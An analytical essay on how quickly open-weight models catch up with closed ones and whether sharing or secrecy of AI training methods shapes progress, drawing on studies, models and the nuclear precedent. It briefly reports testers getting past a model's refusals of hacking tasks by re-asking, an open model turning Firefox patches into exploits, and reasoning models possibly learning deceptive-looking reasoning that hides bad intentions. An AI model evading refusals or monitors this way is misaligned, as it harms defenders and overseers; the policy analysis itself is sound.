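The lag gives people who defend computer systems a warning period. It begins when a closed model, whose users the developer can monitor and ban, gains a dangerous skill, and ends when an open-weight model has the same skill. Training the open-weight model to refuse harmful requests offers little protection. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

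By AISI's figures, defenders have four to seven months between a closed model gaining a capability and an open model matching it. Four months is the safer figure when planning for a specific threat, because open models match about half of releases sooner than the average. Only those who can use the closed model from the start get the full warning period. If a developer gives a model only to a few chosen organisations, everyone else may not learn what it can do until most of that time has passed.

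If open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones, they would repeat the closed models' jumps of April 2026 between August and November. AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its results whether they would do so on schedule. But by October, GLM-5.3 roughly matched the closed models of March or April.

*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports an experiment that month in which GLM-5.3 could work backwards from published security fixes for the Firefox web browser to attacks on six versions of it, at about $1,000 each. Firefox's makers publish the code of these fixes before the repaired version reaches all of the browser's more than 200 million users. Defenders therefore no longer have a warning period for this kind of attack, and the most useful response is to deliver updates sooner after publishing the fix.

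Open-weight models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a 2026 breach, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who replies that a criminal group can change its tactics within a week but a hospital can't. Four months is a long time for a browser company that can update its users' software automatically, but a hospital may need longer to replace one old system.

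## Whether exchange between groups speeds up progress

Exchange can narrow the gap between groups, speed up the whole field, or both. The evidence for the first effect is much better than for the second. A lag of a few months means that followers catch up fast, but not that leaders advance sooner than they would have alone.

### The Hanson-Yudkowsky debate

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in blog posts about whether one AI project could pull far ahead of everyone else. Their posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

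Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that keeps its best tools to itself and uses them to build better tools until it can dominate most industries. He compared it with Douglas Engelbart's laboratory, which had a similar plan. By 1968 the laboratory had hypertext, video conferencing and the computer mouse, but these tools did not make the team radically more productive, and it dispersed after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought this was because a useful tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

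Yudkowsky expected improvements to stay within the project that made them. The AI programs of 2008 were designed so differently that researchers could hardly transfer learned knowledge or code changes from one to another. He thought an AI that could rewrite itself would benefit from each improvement immediately, while its rivals got little or nothing. Hanson replied that new technologies usually start in many incompatible styles and then settle on one, and that loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups with shared standards.

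Hanson was right about the convergence. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of the debate's predictions about 15 years later, points out that most researchers now use neural networks, very often transformers, so an improvement to the transformer helps with text, speech and images alike. The review also judges Hanson more accurate about the importance of computing power, and Yudkowsky more accurate about Cyc, a hand-built database of facts that Hanson had thought promising. But the review's examples are of people sharing their work, while Yudkowsky was writing about AIs that improve themselves. A common design also only makes exchange possible, and doesn't show how much that exchange speeds up anyone's progress.

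Hanson listed information leaks among the things that stop the best competitor from getting far ahead, because leaks let others copy that competitor. He added that somebody who cared mainly about how good the winner is would want more variation between competitors. If everyone copies the current leader, the race could be close, but the winner could be slower than if competitors had varied more.

### A model with invented numbers

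A small calculation with invented numbers shows what the benefit of exchange depends on. Suppose each of five groups finds improvements every year that cut the compute it needs for the same ability by a factor of 1.3. Half of what the other four find reaches a given group, and half of that is new to it.

yearly gain = g^(1 + (n − 1) × r × u)

Here g is the gain from a group's own discoveries, n is the number of groups, r is the share of the other groups' discoveries that reaches it, and u is the share of those that are new to it. If g = 1.3, n = 5, and r and u are both 0.5, the four other groups contribute 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1 extra year's worth of discoveries, so the gain is 1.3^2 = 1.69.

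| Assumption | Yearly gain |
|---|---|
| No exchange | 1.30× |
| Half of the finds arrive, a quarter of those are new | 1.48× |
| Half arrive, half of those are new | 1.69× |
| All arrive, half are new | 2.20× |
| All arrive, all are new | 3.71× |

Even with perfect exchange, duplication cuts the gain from 3.71× to 2.20× if half of the finds are repeats.

Delay by itself lowers a group's gain only in the first year. If the others' discoveries arrive six months late, the group receives only half a year's worth in that year and gains 1.48×. After that it gains 1.69× a year again, because each year it receives the late discoveries from the year before. It stays behind where it would be without the delay by a constant factor of 1.3^0.5, or about 1.14. But a group that waits six months will make some of the same discoveries itself in the meantime, so delay also increases duplication. If this halved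 the share of the others' discoveries that are new to the group, the gain would be 1.48× every year.

The model overestimates the benefit of exchange in at least two ways. First, it assumes that improvements multiply, but they often overlap. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested several training improvements on small models. Multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7×, but the improvements together gave 7.9×. Similar overlap would reduce the model's 1.69× to about 1.42×. Second, the model assumes that groups do just as much research when rivals get half of the results. Kenneth Arrow's work on invention gives reason to doubt this. If each group cut back until its own finds were worth 1.14× a year instead of 1.3×, the benefit would be gone, since 1.14^2 is 1.30.

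Growth economists use a different equation, which Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies to AI research:

speed of progress = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

R is research effort, A is the level of technology and δ is a constant. Economists call λ the stepping-on-toes parameter. A value below 1 means that researchers working in parallel repeat each other's work. With λ = 0.5, for example, doubling the effort makes progress only 1.41 times as fast. Yudkowsky made the same point in 2008, writing that ten thousand researchers can't do in one year what a hundred could do in a hundred years. The other parameter, β, reflects how ideas get harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones.

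If five equal groups pooled all their research, each would have five times as much to draw on. By this equation, they would speed up at first, use up the easy ideas sooner, and then slow to the same growth rate as a group working alone, while staying ahead of it by a constant factor. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of research effort brings 1.07 doublings of efficiency on a fixed set of tasks, so the factor would be 5^1.07, or about 5.6. The 95 percent interval for the estimate is 0.45 to 2.52, which puts the factor anywhere between about 2 and 58. This calculation leaves out research done by AI systems, which is Tadepalli's main subject and could keep growth from slowing.

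Exchange permanently speeds up progress in the first model, while in the second it produces a one-off gain that may be large. Theory alone isn't enough to decide between them.

### A study of 809 models

The most direct attempt to separate shared from private progress comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected the training compute of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They then fitted this equation:

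log-odds of the score = a + b × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The log-odds of a score s are ln(s / (1 − s)), which keeps predicted scores between 0 and 100 percent. The estimate for b is 0.79, so ten times the compute takes a model from 50 percent to about 69. The period effect is what models gained on average over time at the same compute. The developer effect, or "secret sauce", is what one company's models have in common, and the remainder belongs to the individual model. Any effect converts into compute like this:

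compute multiplier = 10^(effect / b)

Models released from July 2024 onwards needed about 7.5 times less compute than models from the first year of the data to get the same score. Their period effect is 0.692, and 10^(0.692 / 0.789) is about 7.5.

Mertens and colleagues attribute 14 to 18 percent of the differences in score to the developer, though the share reaches 34 percent in some of their smaller samples. DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft 60.5 times as efficiently. The largest difference was 61-fold. Among models from the same company, those at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th, so a company apparently can't apply its secrets equally well every time.

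Compute mattered most at the frontier. In the study, it accounts for 77 percent of the performance of the best early model, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and 88 percent of that of the best late model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Efficiency mattered more for small models. Among the major developers, the compute needed to score 15 percent fell 50-fold, and shared and private improvements contributed about equally to this drop.

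The 7.5× figure includes the effect of exchange but doesn't measure it separately. The period effect rises in the same way whether groups copy each other, discover the same things independently or all pay for better data. The estimate is also unstable. It had already reached 7.8× by the middle period, so the regression shows no further shared progress after that. For the ten major developers alone, the coefficients give only 2.2×, which is statistically indistinguishable from no progress. Small developers may therefore have supplied much of the gain by starting from better downloaded weights. The team traced 770 of the models on its main source, a Hugging Face leaderboard, to 211 base models.

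The compute figures are a more serious problem. The appendix lists DeepSeek-V3 at 10^25.8 FLOP, which is what the formula 6 × parameters × training tokens gives for all 671 billion of its parameters instead of the 37 billion active ones. The right figure is about 3.3 × 10^24. Mertens and colleagues therefore seem to have overstated V3's compute 18-fold and understated DeepSeek's efficiency, and they may have done the same for other mixture-of-experts models. The error affects their robustness check, which drops models with third-party compute estimates and so leaves V3 as the best late model. There, compute adds 1.5 to the log-odds and shared progress adds 0.7. With the lower figure for V3 and everything else unchanged, compute would add only about 0.5.

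The main comparison depends on an outside estimate that training GPT-4.5 took 10^27.6 FLOP. That is 40 times 10^26 FLOP, a level the largest training runs probably didn't pass until 2025. If the true figure is a tenth of the estimate, compute's contribution falls from 2.9 to 2.1, still three times that of shared progress. Compute was probably the largest factor at the frontier, but I would not put much weight on the "80 to 90 percent" figure.

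A fixed developer effect is a single number for a company's whole record from 2022 to 2025. If a secret gave a company a lead for six months and then leaked, the regression would attribute the lead partly to individual models and partly to the later period. The number also doesn't separate the effect of a secret method from the effect of using a stronger model as a teacher. Microsoft's small Phi models are known for their synthetic training text, and part of their 60.5× may come from using a stronger model this way. The estimates are also least certain for the companies that probably have the most secrets. OpenAI's estimated effect is about 10×, but the margin of error is so wide that the company may have no advantage.

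MMLU-Pro is an exam, so its scores are weak evidence of how well models handle long coding tasks or use tools. On a set of hard mathematics problems, shared progress was 11× instead of 7.5×, and the gap between models from the same company was 186-fold. The study also excludes reasoning models, so it misses one of the fastest known cases of a method spreading.

### Where algorithmic progress comes from

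The effect of exchange also depends on which improvements groups have to share. Earlier research had estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from small models, measured the loss, and extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2023. They could account for a 3,360-fold reduction. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of it came from two changes. One was the move to transformers from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The other was training models on more text for their size. The smaller improvements they tested reduced compute less than tenfold in total.

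This result favours Yudkowsky's few big insights over Hanson's thousands of small ones. But Google published the transformer and DeepMind published a better balance between model size and amount of training text, so everyone else could learn both by reading the papers. A group that had worked in isolation since 2012 would have had to invent the transformer on its own. This is probably the best single piece of evidence that exchange has sped up the field.

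A group with more chips can gain more from the same paper. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows from 6.3× at 10^15 FLOP to 26× at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. It also warns that the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, so the conclusions about 2023 depend on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude.

Other researchers attribute most progress to data. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data has had a much larger effect than most recent changes to models. Patel and Han tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) by comparing public model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. The text made the larger difference, though they call it naive to conclude that the work on models hardly mattered. Gundlach estimates in *Measuring the Dark Energy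 of AI Progress* that algorithmic progress is about 1.6× a year when data and model size stay fixed. Anson Ho of Epoch AI guesses 10× a year for all software and data improvements combined, with a range from 2× to 50×.

If data is behind most of the progress, published methods get too much credit for it, because companies describe their methods far more readily than they release their data. Exchange between groups still plays a part, since the text collections that Patel and Han compared were all public.

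### Spillovers and a tenfold gap in compute

In Epoch AI's newsletter in April 2026, Ho considered whether exchange between groups could make up for a shortage of chips. Anthropic had spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Ho argued that a shared technique closes such a gap only if it helps the poorer company more, because the gap stays the same if both become twice as efficient.

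Ho sees little reason to expect that it would. Large companies read academic papers and study open models, and they hire from small laboratories at least as easily as small laboratories hire from them. They can also run more experiments, and they gain more from methods that work best at scale. Google and OpenAI, which both have a lot of compute, developed transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Ho also cites a study of companies in general, which found that when others working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10 percent, a company's own market value rises by 2 to 3 percent. He admits that this isn't directly comparable, but it hardly suggests an effect large enough to replace nine-tenths of a company's chips.

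The invented example also supports this. Suppose the poorer company received everybody's discoveries and gained 1.69× a year, while the richer one received nothing and gained 1.3×. The gap between them would shrink by a factor of 1.3 a year, so a tenfold gap would take almost nine years to close.

Ho doesn't rule out that a company with a tenth of the compute could compete, especially after another breakthrough as large as reasoning models. He argues that a shortage of chips pushes companies to look for savings and take risks on unusual ideas, and that these ideas can succeed, as DeepSeek's MLA and GRPO did. He also counts the quick imitations of AlphaFold 2 and o1 as evidence that copying can work. R1 may have taken only a tenth of o1's compute, although the figure for o1 is speculative. Distillation also helps companies catch up.

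His argument is about who wins, and it is consistent with exchange speeding up everyone's progress. If spillovers run in both directions, the leaders benefit too, and the frontier advances faster even though the gap between companies stays the same.

### Duplicated work, a single approach and the limit of compute

Secrecy wastes research effort because companies that don't publish their failures repeat each other's. Exchange can also waste effort by drawing companies to the same problem at once. Several put people and chips into one problem after OpenAI announced o1, and much of that work must have overlapped.

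A field that shares everything may also settle on one approach too early. Researchers usually test ideas on small models first, and Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods could do worse than the standard one at small scale but better at large scale. If every group reads about the poor small-scale result, nobody pays for the large test. A few isolated groups with different habits would be more likely to try it. This objection is hard to weigh because nobody knows how many good ideas the field has missed this way.

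Compute limits the benefit of exchange more predictably. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. In the invented example, the product of compute and efficiency would grow 5 × 1.3 = 6.5 times a year without exchange and 5 × 1.69 = 8.45 times with it. If ability rises by the same amount each time this product doubles, exchange speeds up progress at the frontier by about 14 percent, so the field does in twelve months what would otherwise take almost fourteen. Perfect exchange with no duplication would fit nearly nineteen months of progress into twelve.

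### No second field to compare with

Nobody has been able to observe the same field developing without exchange between groups. The leading companies now publish much less about their methods than in 2020, yet progress on Epoch's general index has sped up, so fast progress evidently doesn't require the leaders to publish openly. But this is a poor test of what isolation would do, because spending on chips grew enormously over the same years, AI took over more of the research, and staff moves, open-weight models and rumours kept spreading ideas between companies.

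Exchange between groups has almost certainly sped up progress over the past decade, because nearly every group builds on the transformer, a design that one company published. How much exchange adds today is far less certain. A company that cut itself off tomorrow would keep everything it has already learned and lose only what others discover afterward. If it had plenty of chips and good researchers, it might not notice the loss for a year or more, unless another group found something as important as the transformer.

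## Whether keeping methods secret still works

Each developer has a reason to keep its own methods secret, because it can publish nothing and still read what everyone else publishes. The leading companies now withhold far more than they did in 2019. Over the same years, many more groups have become able to discover the same methods on their own.

### What developers withhold, and since when

When OpenAI announced GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, in February 2019, AI researchers routinely shared the software they built, as Shevlane describes in *Artefacts of Intelligence*. OpenAI released a much smaller model and withheld the full one, citing "concerns about malicious applications" in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It then released larger versions in stages, pausing between them to study the risks. The largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, came out in November.

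By May 2019, researchers at the University of Washington and Ai2 had built a model similar to GPT-2, according to OpenAI's six-month review, but like OpenAI they withheld their large versions. From August, other developers released larger language models, as OpenAI acknowledged when it published the last version of GPT-2. OpenAI's restriction worked only as long as the other groups that could build such a model also withheld theirs.

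OpenAI and DeepMind delayed announcing GPT-3 and Gopher. In a study for Rethink Priorities, Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper about four months sooner, and DeepMind the Gopher paper about nine months sooner. Both seem to have waited partly to understand the possible harms first. The delays probably slowed rivals considerably, since Cottier found that publicity about GPT-3 helped them more than anything else.

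The papers described nearly all of the design and training settings when they came out. Cottier estimates that knowing the settings saves someone copying a model about 8 percent of the computing (range 1 to 20 percent). He thinks companies published so much partly to attract good researchers, who want credit for their work and want others to be able to reproduce it.

OpenAI revealed far less about o1 in 2024. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 for what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Companies reveal least about their training data, their training compute, and what happens after release.

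Some of the fall comes from changes in the index. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that the 2025 edition was the first to update the criteria. That edition also added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, which lowered the average. A change in procedure also contributed to the 2024 peak, because companies began filing their own reports that year, and these contained a good deal of new information.

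Still, six companies lost points between the two editions, 15.5 on average. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral lost 37 points, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between 2 and 6. Some of the decline came from companies no longer disclosing information they had previously shared. The Israeli company AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

Three of the most influential open-weight developers, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged only 30 points on the index. The index is only a rough guide to secrecy about methods, because many of its criteria concern other matters, such as data labour and usage policies. DeepSeek scored poorly even though it has explained its training methods in more detail than most developers.

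### How long a secret lasts

Suppose a company has found a better training method and told nobody. N rivals are capable of finding it, and each does so at the same rate, h per year. The chance that none of them has found it after t years is:

chance that no rival knows = e^(−N × h × t)

On average, the first rival finds it after:

1 / (N × h) years

With h = 0.25, each rival has about a 22 percent chance of finding the method within a year. What happens next depends on whether the finder publishes:

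| Capable rivals | First rival finds the method after | A given rival waits, if the first finder publishes | A given rival waits, if every finder stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 years | 2 years | 4 years |
| 5 | 10 months | 10 months | 4 years |
| 12 | 4 months | 4 months | 4 years |

If every rival stays silent, each has to find the method alone, which takes 1/h years on average however many others are looking. Proliferation therefore weakens secrecy mostly through the groups that publish. If three of the twelve rivals publish whatever they find, the method becomes public after an average of 1/(3 × 0.25) years, or 16 months. A silent rival gets it after a year on average, because it might find the method itself before anyone publishes. If only one rival published, a silent rival would wait two years on average. Adding silent rivals doesn't change these waiting times.

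The discovery that developers were training overly large models on too little text followed this pattern. People at OpenAI and Anthropic knew about it before DeepMind published it, according to Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*. At least three companies had the finding, but most of the field learned of it only when DeepMind published it. The three may not have found it independently, since Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI.

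Today the groups that publish their methods are mainly Chinese open-weight developers and nonprofits such as Ai2. Some of the Chinese companies have already tightened their licences. If the Chinese companies also stopped describing their methods, secrets could last longer even while the number of capable groups kept growing.

Rivals that discover a method and keep quiet about it still make the secret somewhat less safe, because their staff can leave or talk. Suppose each group that knows the method has a 10 percent yearly rate of leaking it to everyone. At first only the original company knows it, so the combined rate is 10 percent. After a year, an average of 2.7 of the twelve rivals know it too, and the combined rate is about 37 percent.

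The least realistic assumption is that h stays constant. It jumps when a product shows that something is possible, as o1 did, and rises as the necessary tools and chips spread. For GPT-3, Cottier estimates that another group would have taken about six months, which corresponds to an N × h of 2 a year before anyone knew the result.

Some methods are harder to discover than others, and rivals who read the same papers tend to find or miss the same ones. Suppose half of all secrets are easy, with h = 0.45, and half are hard, with h = 0.05, so that the average is still 0.25. With twelve rivals, an easy secret lasts about two months and a hard one 20 months, so the average life is 11 months instead of four. A company with many secrets should expect most to be short-lived and a few to last much longer, but it cannot reliably tell which. A method that works only in the largest training runs will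 probably last longer, because few developers can test it.

Publishing a method doesn't mean others will use it right away, as the slow uptake of GRPO showed. A company can also lose its advantage without anyone leaking or rediscovering its method, if somebody finds a better one.

### What it takes to guard a method

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, sets out what it would take to protect a method from theft. The researchers consulted 20 experts and extended an earlier RAND study on protecting model weights.

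A company can keep weights on a few servers and watch everything that leaves them, but it can't do this with methods, because researchers need to know them to do their work. A method often exists in code, documents, messages and people's heads at once. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable a method is and how easy it is to protect. The idea behind the transformer, for example, was simple enough that it could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

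Some methods can also be detected by using the model. Any customer could see that o1 reasoned before answering, but users can't see a small change to the training settings. Most of the weak points that worried the experts were ordinary, such as careless conversation, badly configured systems, departing staff and outside suppliers.

The study describes five levels of security, each meant to stop a more capable attacker:

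| Level | Attacker | What the developer adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with up to $1,000 | Standard company security |
| 2 | A professional hacker with up to $10,000 | Staff training, exit procedures, and sharing sensitive work only with teams that need it |
| 3 | A criminal group with up to $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments, and monitoring of staff and data |
| 4 | A state agency with up to $10 million | Separate encryption for each compartment, isolated networks, and limits on travel and remote work |
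| 5 | A top-priority state operation with up to $1 billion | Physically separate sites, security clearance, no remote work, and possibly housing on site |

Compartments are central to the scheme. A company divides its methods into groups and gives each employee access only to what their work requires, so no single person can reveal everything. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the drawback with an imaginary researcher who selects training data and needs to know how another team's secret recipe responds to different text. At level 1 she reads the whole recipe in that team's files. At level 2 her manager asks the other team for a summary. At level 3 the summary leaves out the techniques and reaches her through a channel that records the transfer.

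By level 4, two people have to approve her request, and her computer tracks every document she writes using the answer. At level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. She sends her question through an administrator, two researchers write a reply, a security officer reviews it, and staff deliver it by hand.

Secrecy is a serious handicap in a field where people often make progress by combining ideas from different teams. The first two levels of secrecy cost little, and many AI companies may already have reached them. Level 3 resembles the practice of defence contractors. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think companies might need government support and years of preparation to reach levels 4 and 5.

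The study doesn't estimate how much any level would slow research. Its experts mostly agreed that the top levels are expensive but disagreed about whether they are worth it. Only one of the 20 was listed as an expert in AI research, so the study is a better guide to the threats than to what researchers would lose.

Security cannot stop rivals from discovering the same methods independently. A company may take years to build an isolated site, and by then rivals will have found most of the methods it had when construction began. The site therefore makes sense only if the company keeps developing new methods to protect.

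### How much the secrets are worth

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for keeping methods secret in *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay about the race to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. He estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability about 3.2-fold each year. He expected American companies to be years ahead by default, and thought the secrets they could keep from China were worth a 10- to 100-fold increase in compute, or two to four years of progress at his estimated rate. By comparison, he thought export controls made computing perhaps three times as expensive for Chinese companies.

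Aschenbrenner described security at the leading companies as little better than an ordinary start-up's, and predicted that they would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. He thought the companies could protect their secrets, because only dozens of people at each one need to know the details of a given breakthrough. He pointed out that trading firms keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation.

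Aschenbrenner's 24-month window ended in June 2026. He had named reinforcement learning as a likely source of the next breakthrough, and Chinese companies had reasoning models well before the window closed. But the public evidence suggests that R1 drew on DeepSeek's own experiments, earlier published research, OpenAI's announcement and perhaps some outputs from OpenAI's models. Better security at OpenAI would have prevented none of these. A successful theft may leave no public trace, so leaks could still have played a part.

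The lag between the two countries also looks small next to his estimate. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, which at his rate of progress is worth:

10^(0.5 × 7/12) ≈ 2.0

That is twice the compute rather than ten times. Aschenbrenner could reply that the gap is small because the secrets leaked. Shlegeris notes that distillation may also hide part of a larger gap in methods. But China's chip shortage accounts for some of the lag, so secret methods can account for less of it. Mertens and colleagues did find large differences in efficiency between developers, so some companies may well have valuable methods that others lack.

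Aschenbrenner answers the objection that security slows research by comparing a country that keeps its lead at 90 percent speed with one that loses everything at once. The choice is closer for a company whose methods would otherwise leak more slowly. If security slows its research by 10 percent, it loses 1.2 months of progress every year. Suppose that in return every method reaches its rivals four months later, and that the rivals' own research continues at the same pace. The delay adds four months to the company's lead, but only once, so the slowdown cancels the gain after three years and four months. Somebody who expects the decisive years to come soon, as Aschenbrenner does, could still reasonably accept the slowdown.

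Shlegeris considered the value of secrets by asking how far into the future a crystal ball would have to see to be as useful to him as a job inside a leading AI company. In 2026 he guessed 2.5 months, and the median answer from the company employees he asked was similar.

Shlegeris thinks methods are the least important part of what insiders know. Open-weight models reveal a good deal about how developers train their models, and the few big secrets he lists are now mostly public. OpenAI had the approach behind o1 for at least ten months before releasing the model, but competition now pushes companies to release models sooner. Shlegeris has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew about the approach.

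Shlegeris's figure and Aschenbrenner's measure different things, so the first does not refute the second. Shlegeris wants information that helps make AI safe, and most details of network design hardly matter for that, though a rival company would value them far more. He is also unusually well connected and hears a lot of gossip, so an ordinary outsider would probably gain more than 2.5 months from the job. Both estimates are personal judgements, and nobody has surveyed enough insiders to test either one.

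### The nuclear precedent

Aschenbrenner's historical model is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to stop publishing their fission research. Enrico Fermi had found that graphite absorbs few enough neutrons to be useful in a reactor, and Szilard eventually persuaded him to keep the result secret. In early 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe made the same measurement, got it wrong and ruled graphite out. The German project turned to heavy water instead.

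Aschenbrenner thinks this mistake doomed the German project. That is probably too strong, since the project was also far smaller than the American one. But secrecy did work, because Fermi withheld a number that would have shown German scientists their error. Similarly, an AI company whose experiment fails has no one else's result to compare with its own until somebody publishes a working version.

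The Soviet case is less encouraging for secrecy. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, fewer than one in a thousand people on the American bomb project spied for the Soviet Union, but they passed on about 10,000 pages. Two spies independently supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a copy of it. The historian David Holloway judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying. Another historian, Michael Gordin, doubts that the spying saved any time, because Soviet scientists rechecked everything, though he agrees that it greatly reduced their uncertainty.

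The United States also gave away the outline of its atomic bomb project when it published the Smyth Report, an official account, days after the bombing of Hiroshima. The report left out many technical details, which General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, regarded as the real secrets. His critics thought a rival would save more time by learning which general approach had worked, and Gordin considers them more right than wrong. OpenAI withheld the details of o1 and rivals still followed within months, which also supports the critics.

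Stolen designs also weakened control over materials. The United States and its allies controlled most of the world's high-quality uranium ore, which made one type of bomb slow and expensive for the Soviet Union to build. The plutonium design avoided this problem because the poorer Soviet ore was good enough for it. Better training methods can weaken controls on chips in the same way.

Two or three years would be a long time for most AI secrets to last. Building the atomic bomb required reactors and a huge industrial effort, and the United States had few serious competitors. By contrast, a few dozen groups can now train a capable language model, and they can test many ideas on rented chips within days.

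Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, suggests that a field might reasonably keep information secret under three conditions: others are unlikely to discover it, its harmful uses are large compared with its benefits, and controls can contain it. Few training methods now meet the first condition. Wellerstein also warns that controls, once introduced, "don't go away fast".

### What outsiders lose

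Secrecy about training makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether a model is safe. Shlegeris considers the details of training the most important thing insiders know. Companies have published very little about how they train a model's character, or how they combine safety training with reinforcement learning.

He would also like to know how the training affects a reasoning model's written reasoning, which safety researchers read for signs of bad intentions. If a developer rewards answers that look good, the model may also learn to write reasoning that looks good, even if its intentions are bad. Outsiders can't estimate how serious this is without knowing what the developer rewarded.

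Wan and colleagues found that companies publish many test results but often disclose too little about their methods for anyone else to repeat the tests. None of the companies adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the test questions.

Companies could fix much of this without helping their rivals. A competitor can't learn how to train a model from an account of how one misbehaved during testing, or from figures on how customers use it. The interests of safety researchers and competitors overlap most in the details of reinforcement learning, but a company can show these to a regulator without publishing them. California already requires large developers to report to a state office every three months on the risks of models they use internally. Disclosing details privately keeps the method secret, but only a few officials can then check the company's claims.

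The argument that secrecy makes AI safer depends on the extra time it could give whoever is ahead. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one or two years would leave time for safety work, while a lead of one or two months would leave none. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* describes one mathematical model of a technology race that supports this view, and another in which a competitor far behind takes greater risks because it has no other way to win. Even with a long lead, the leader would still have to choose to use the time for safety work.

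### Methods, weights, access and chips

A developer or government that wants to slow the spread of AI can try to hide methods, guard weights, restrict who may use a model, or control chips. Each new group that can build models affects these efforts differently.

It does most damage to hidden methods. Every capable group might rediscover a method, and any that publishes ends the secret for everyone.

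A company can still guard its model's weights, however many other groups learn to build models. Moonshot's engineers, for example, can't work out the weights of an Anthropic model from knowing how to train their own. Guarding weights becomes less valuable over time, though, because a thief has little reason to steal a model when an equally good one can be downloaded.

Similarly, Anthropic can decide who uses Mythos, but restricting access keeps an ability from the public only until somebody releases an open-weight model that has it. Recently, that has taken between a few months and most of a year.

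Controls on computing are the least affected, because a group that knows how to train a model still needs chips. But better methods weaken these controls too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a group limited to a tenth of the compute it needs today would have enough after about 27 months. The most advanced models would have improved by then, so the controls would still keep the group behind, but they would no longer keep it from today's abilities. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, concludes that export controls can delay the spread of AI but may not contain it permanently. He argues that in the long run, controlling the models matters less than controlling the means of using them to do harm.

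### When AI systems do the research

AI systems that do research should help rivals rediscover methods faster, but they also help the leader find new ones. The model of a secret's life can include both effects. If the leader makes d discoveries a year, and each stays unknown to rivals for 1/(N × h) years on average, then the number of methods that only the leader knows at any time is about:

d / (N × h)

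With twelve discoveries a year, twelve rivals and h = 0.25, the leader has four such methods. If AI doubles everyone's pace, d becomes 24 and h becomes 0.5. Each secret then lasts two months instead of four, but the leader still has four secrets. If AI doubles only the leader's pace, the leader has eight.

So the outcome depends mainly on who has the better AI systems for doing research and the chips to run them. The leading companies currently have the advantage in both, because they have the most chips and can use their best models before anyone else. Rivals will probably catch up fastest on ideas that an AI system can test cheaply on small models. An idea that works only at large scale still needs an expensive training run to confirm it, no matter how capable the system that proposed it.

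Automation could also make secrets easier to guard. A company with fewer human researchers has fewer people who might join a competitor or reveal its methods in conversation, and it can restrict and monitor AI researchers in ways that no employee would accept. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out the new risk that an AI assistant with wide access to a company's files could reveal one compartment's contents to staff in another.

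Shlegeris expects the insiders' advantage to shrink at first, while competition forces companies to release their models quickly. It could then grow a lot if one company's AI speeds up its own research enough to put it clearly ahead. That company could keep its best models to itself, and outsiders could stop hearing the gossip they rely on. Learning of developments a month before outsiders would also mean knowing about more progress than it does now.

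If a model could do AI research by itself, its weights would be worth guarding more than any single method. Aschenbrenner's greatest fear is that China steals the weights of such a model. A thief with the weights and enough chips would not need the leader's notes, because the model could work out the methods again and go on to find new ones. The weights would at least be easier to protect than what employees remember, because they are a file on the leader's own servers.
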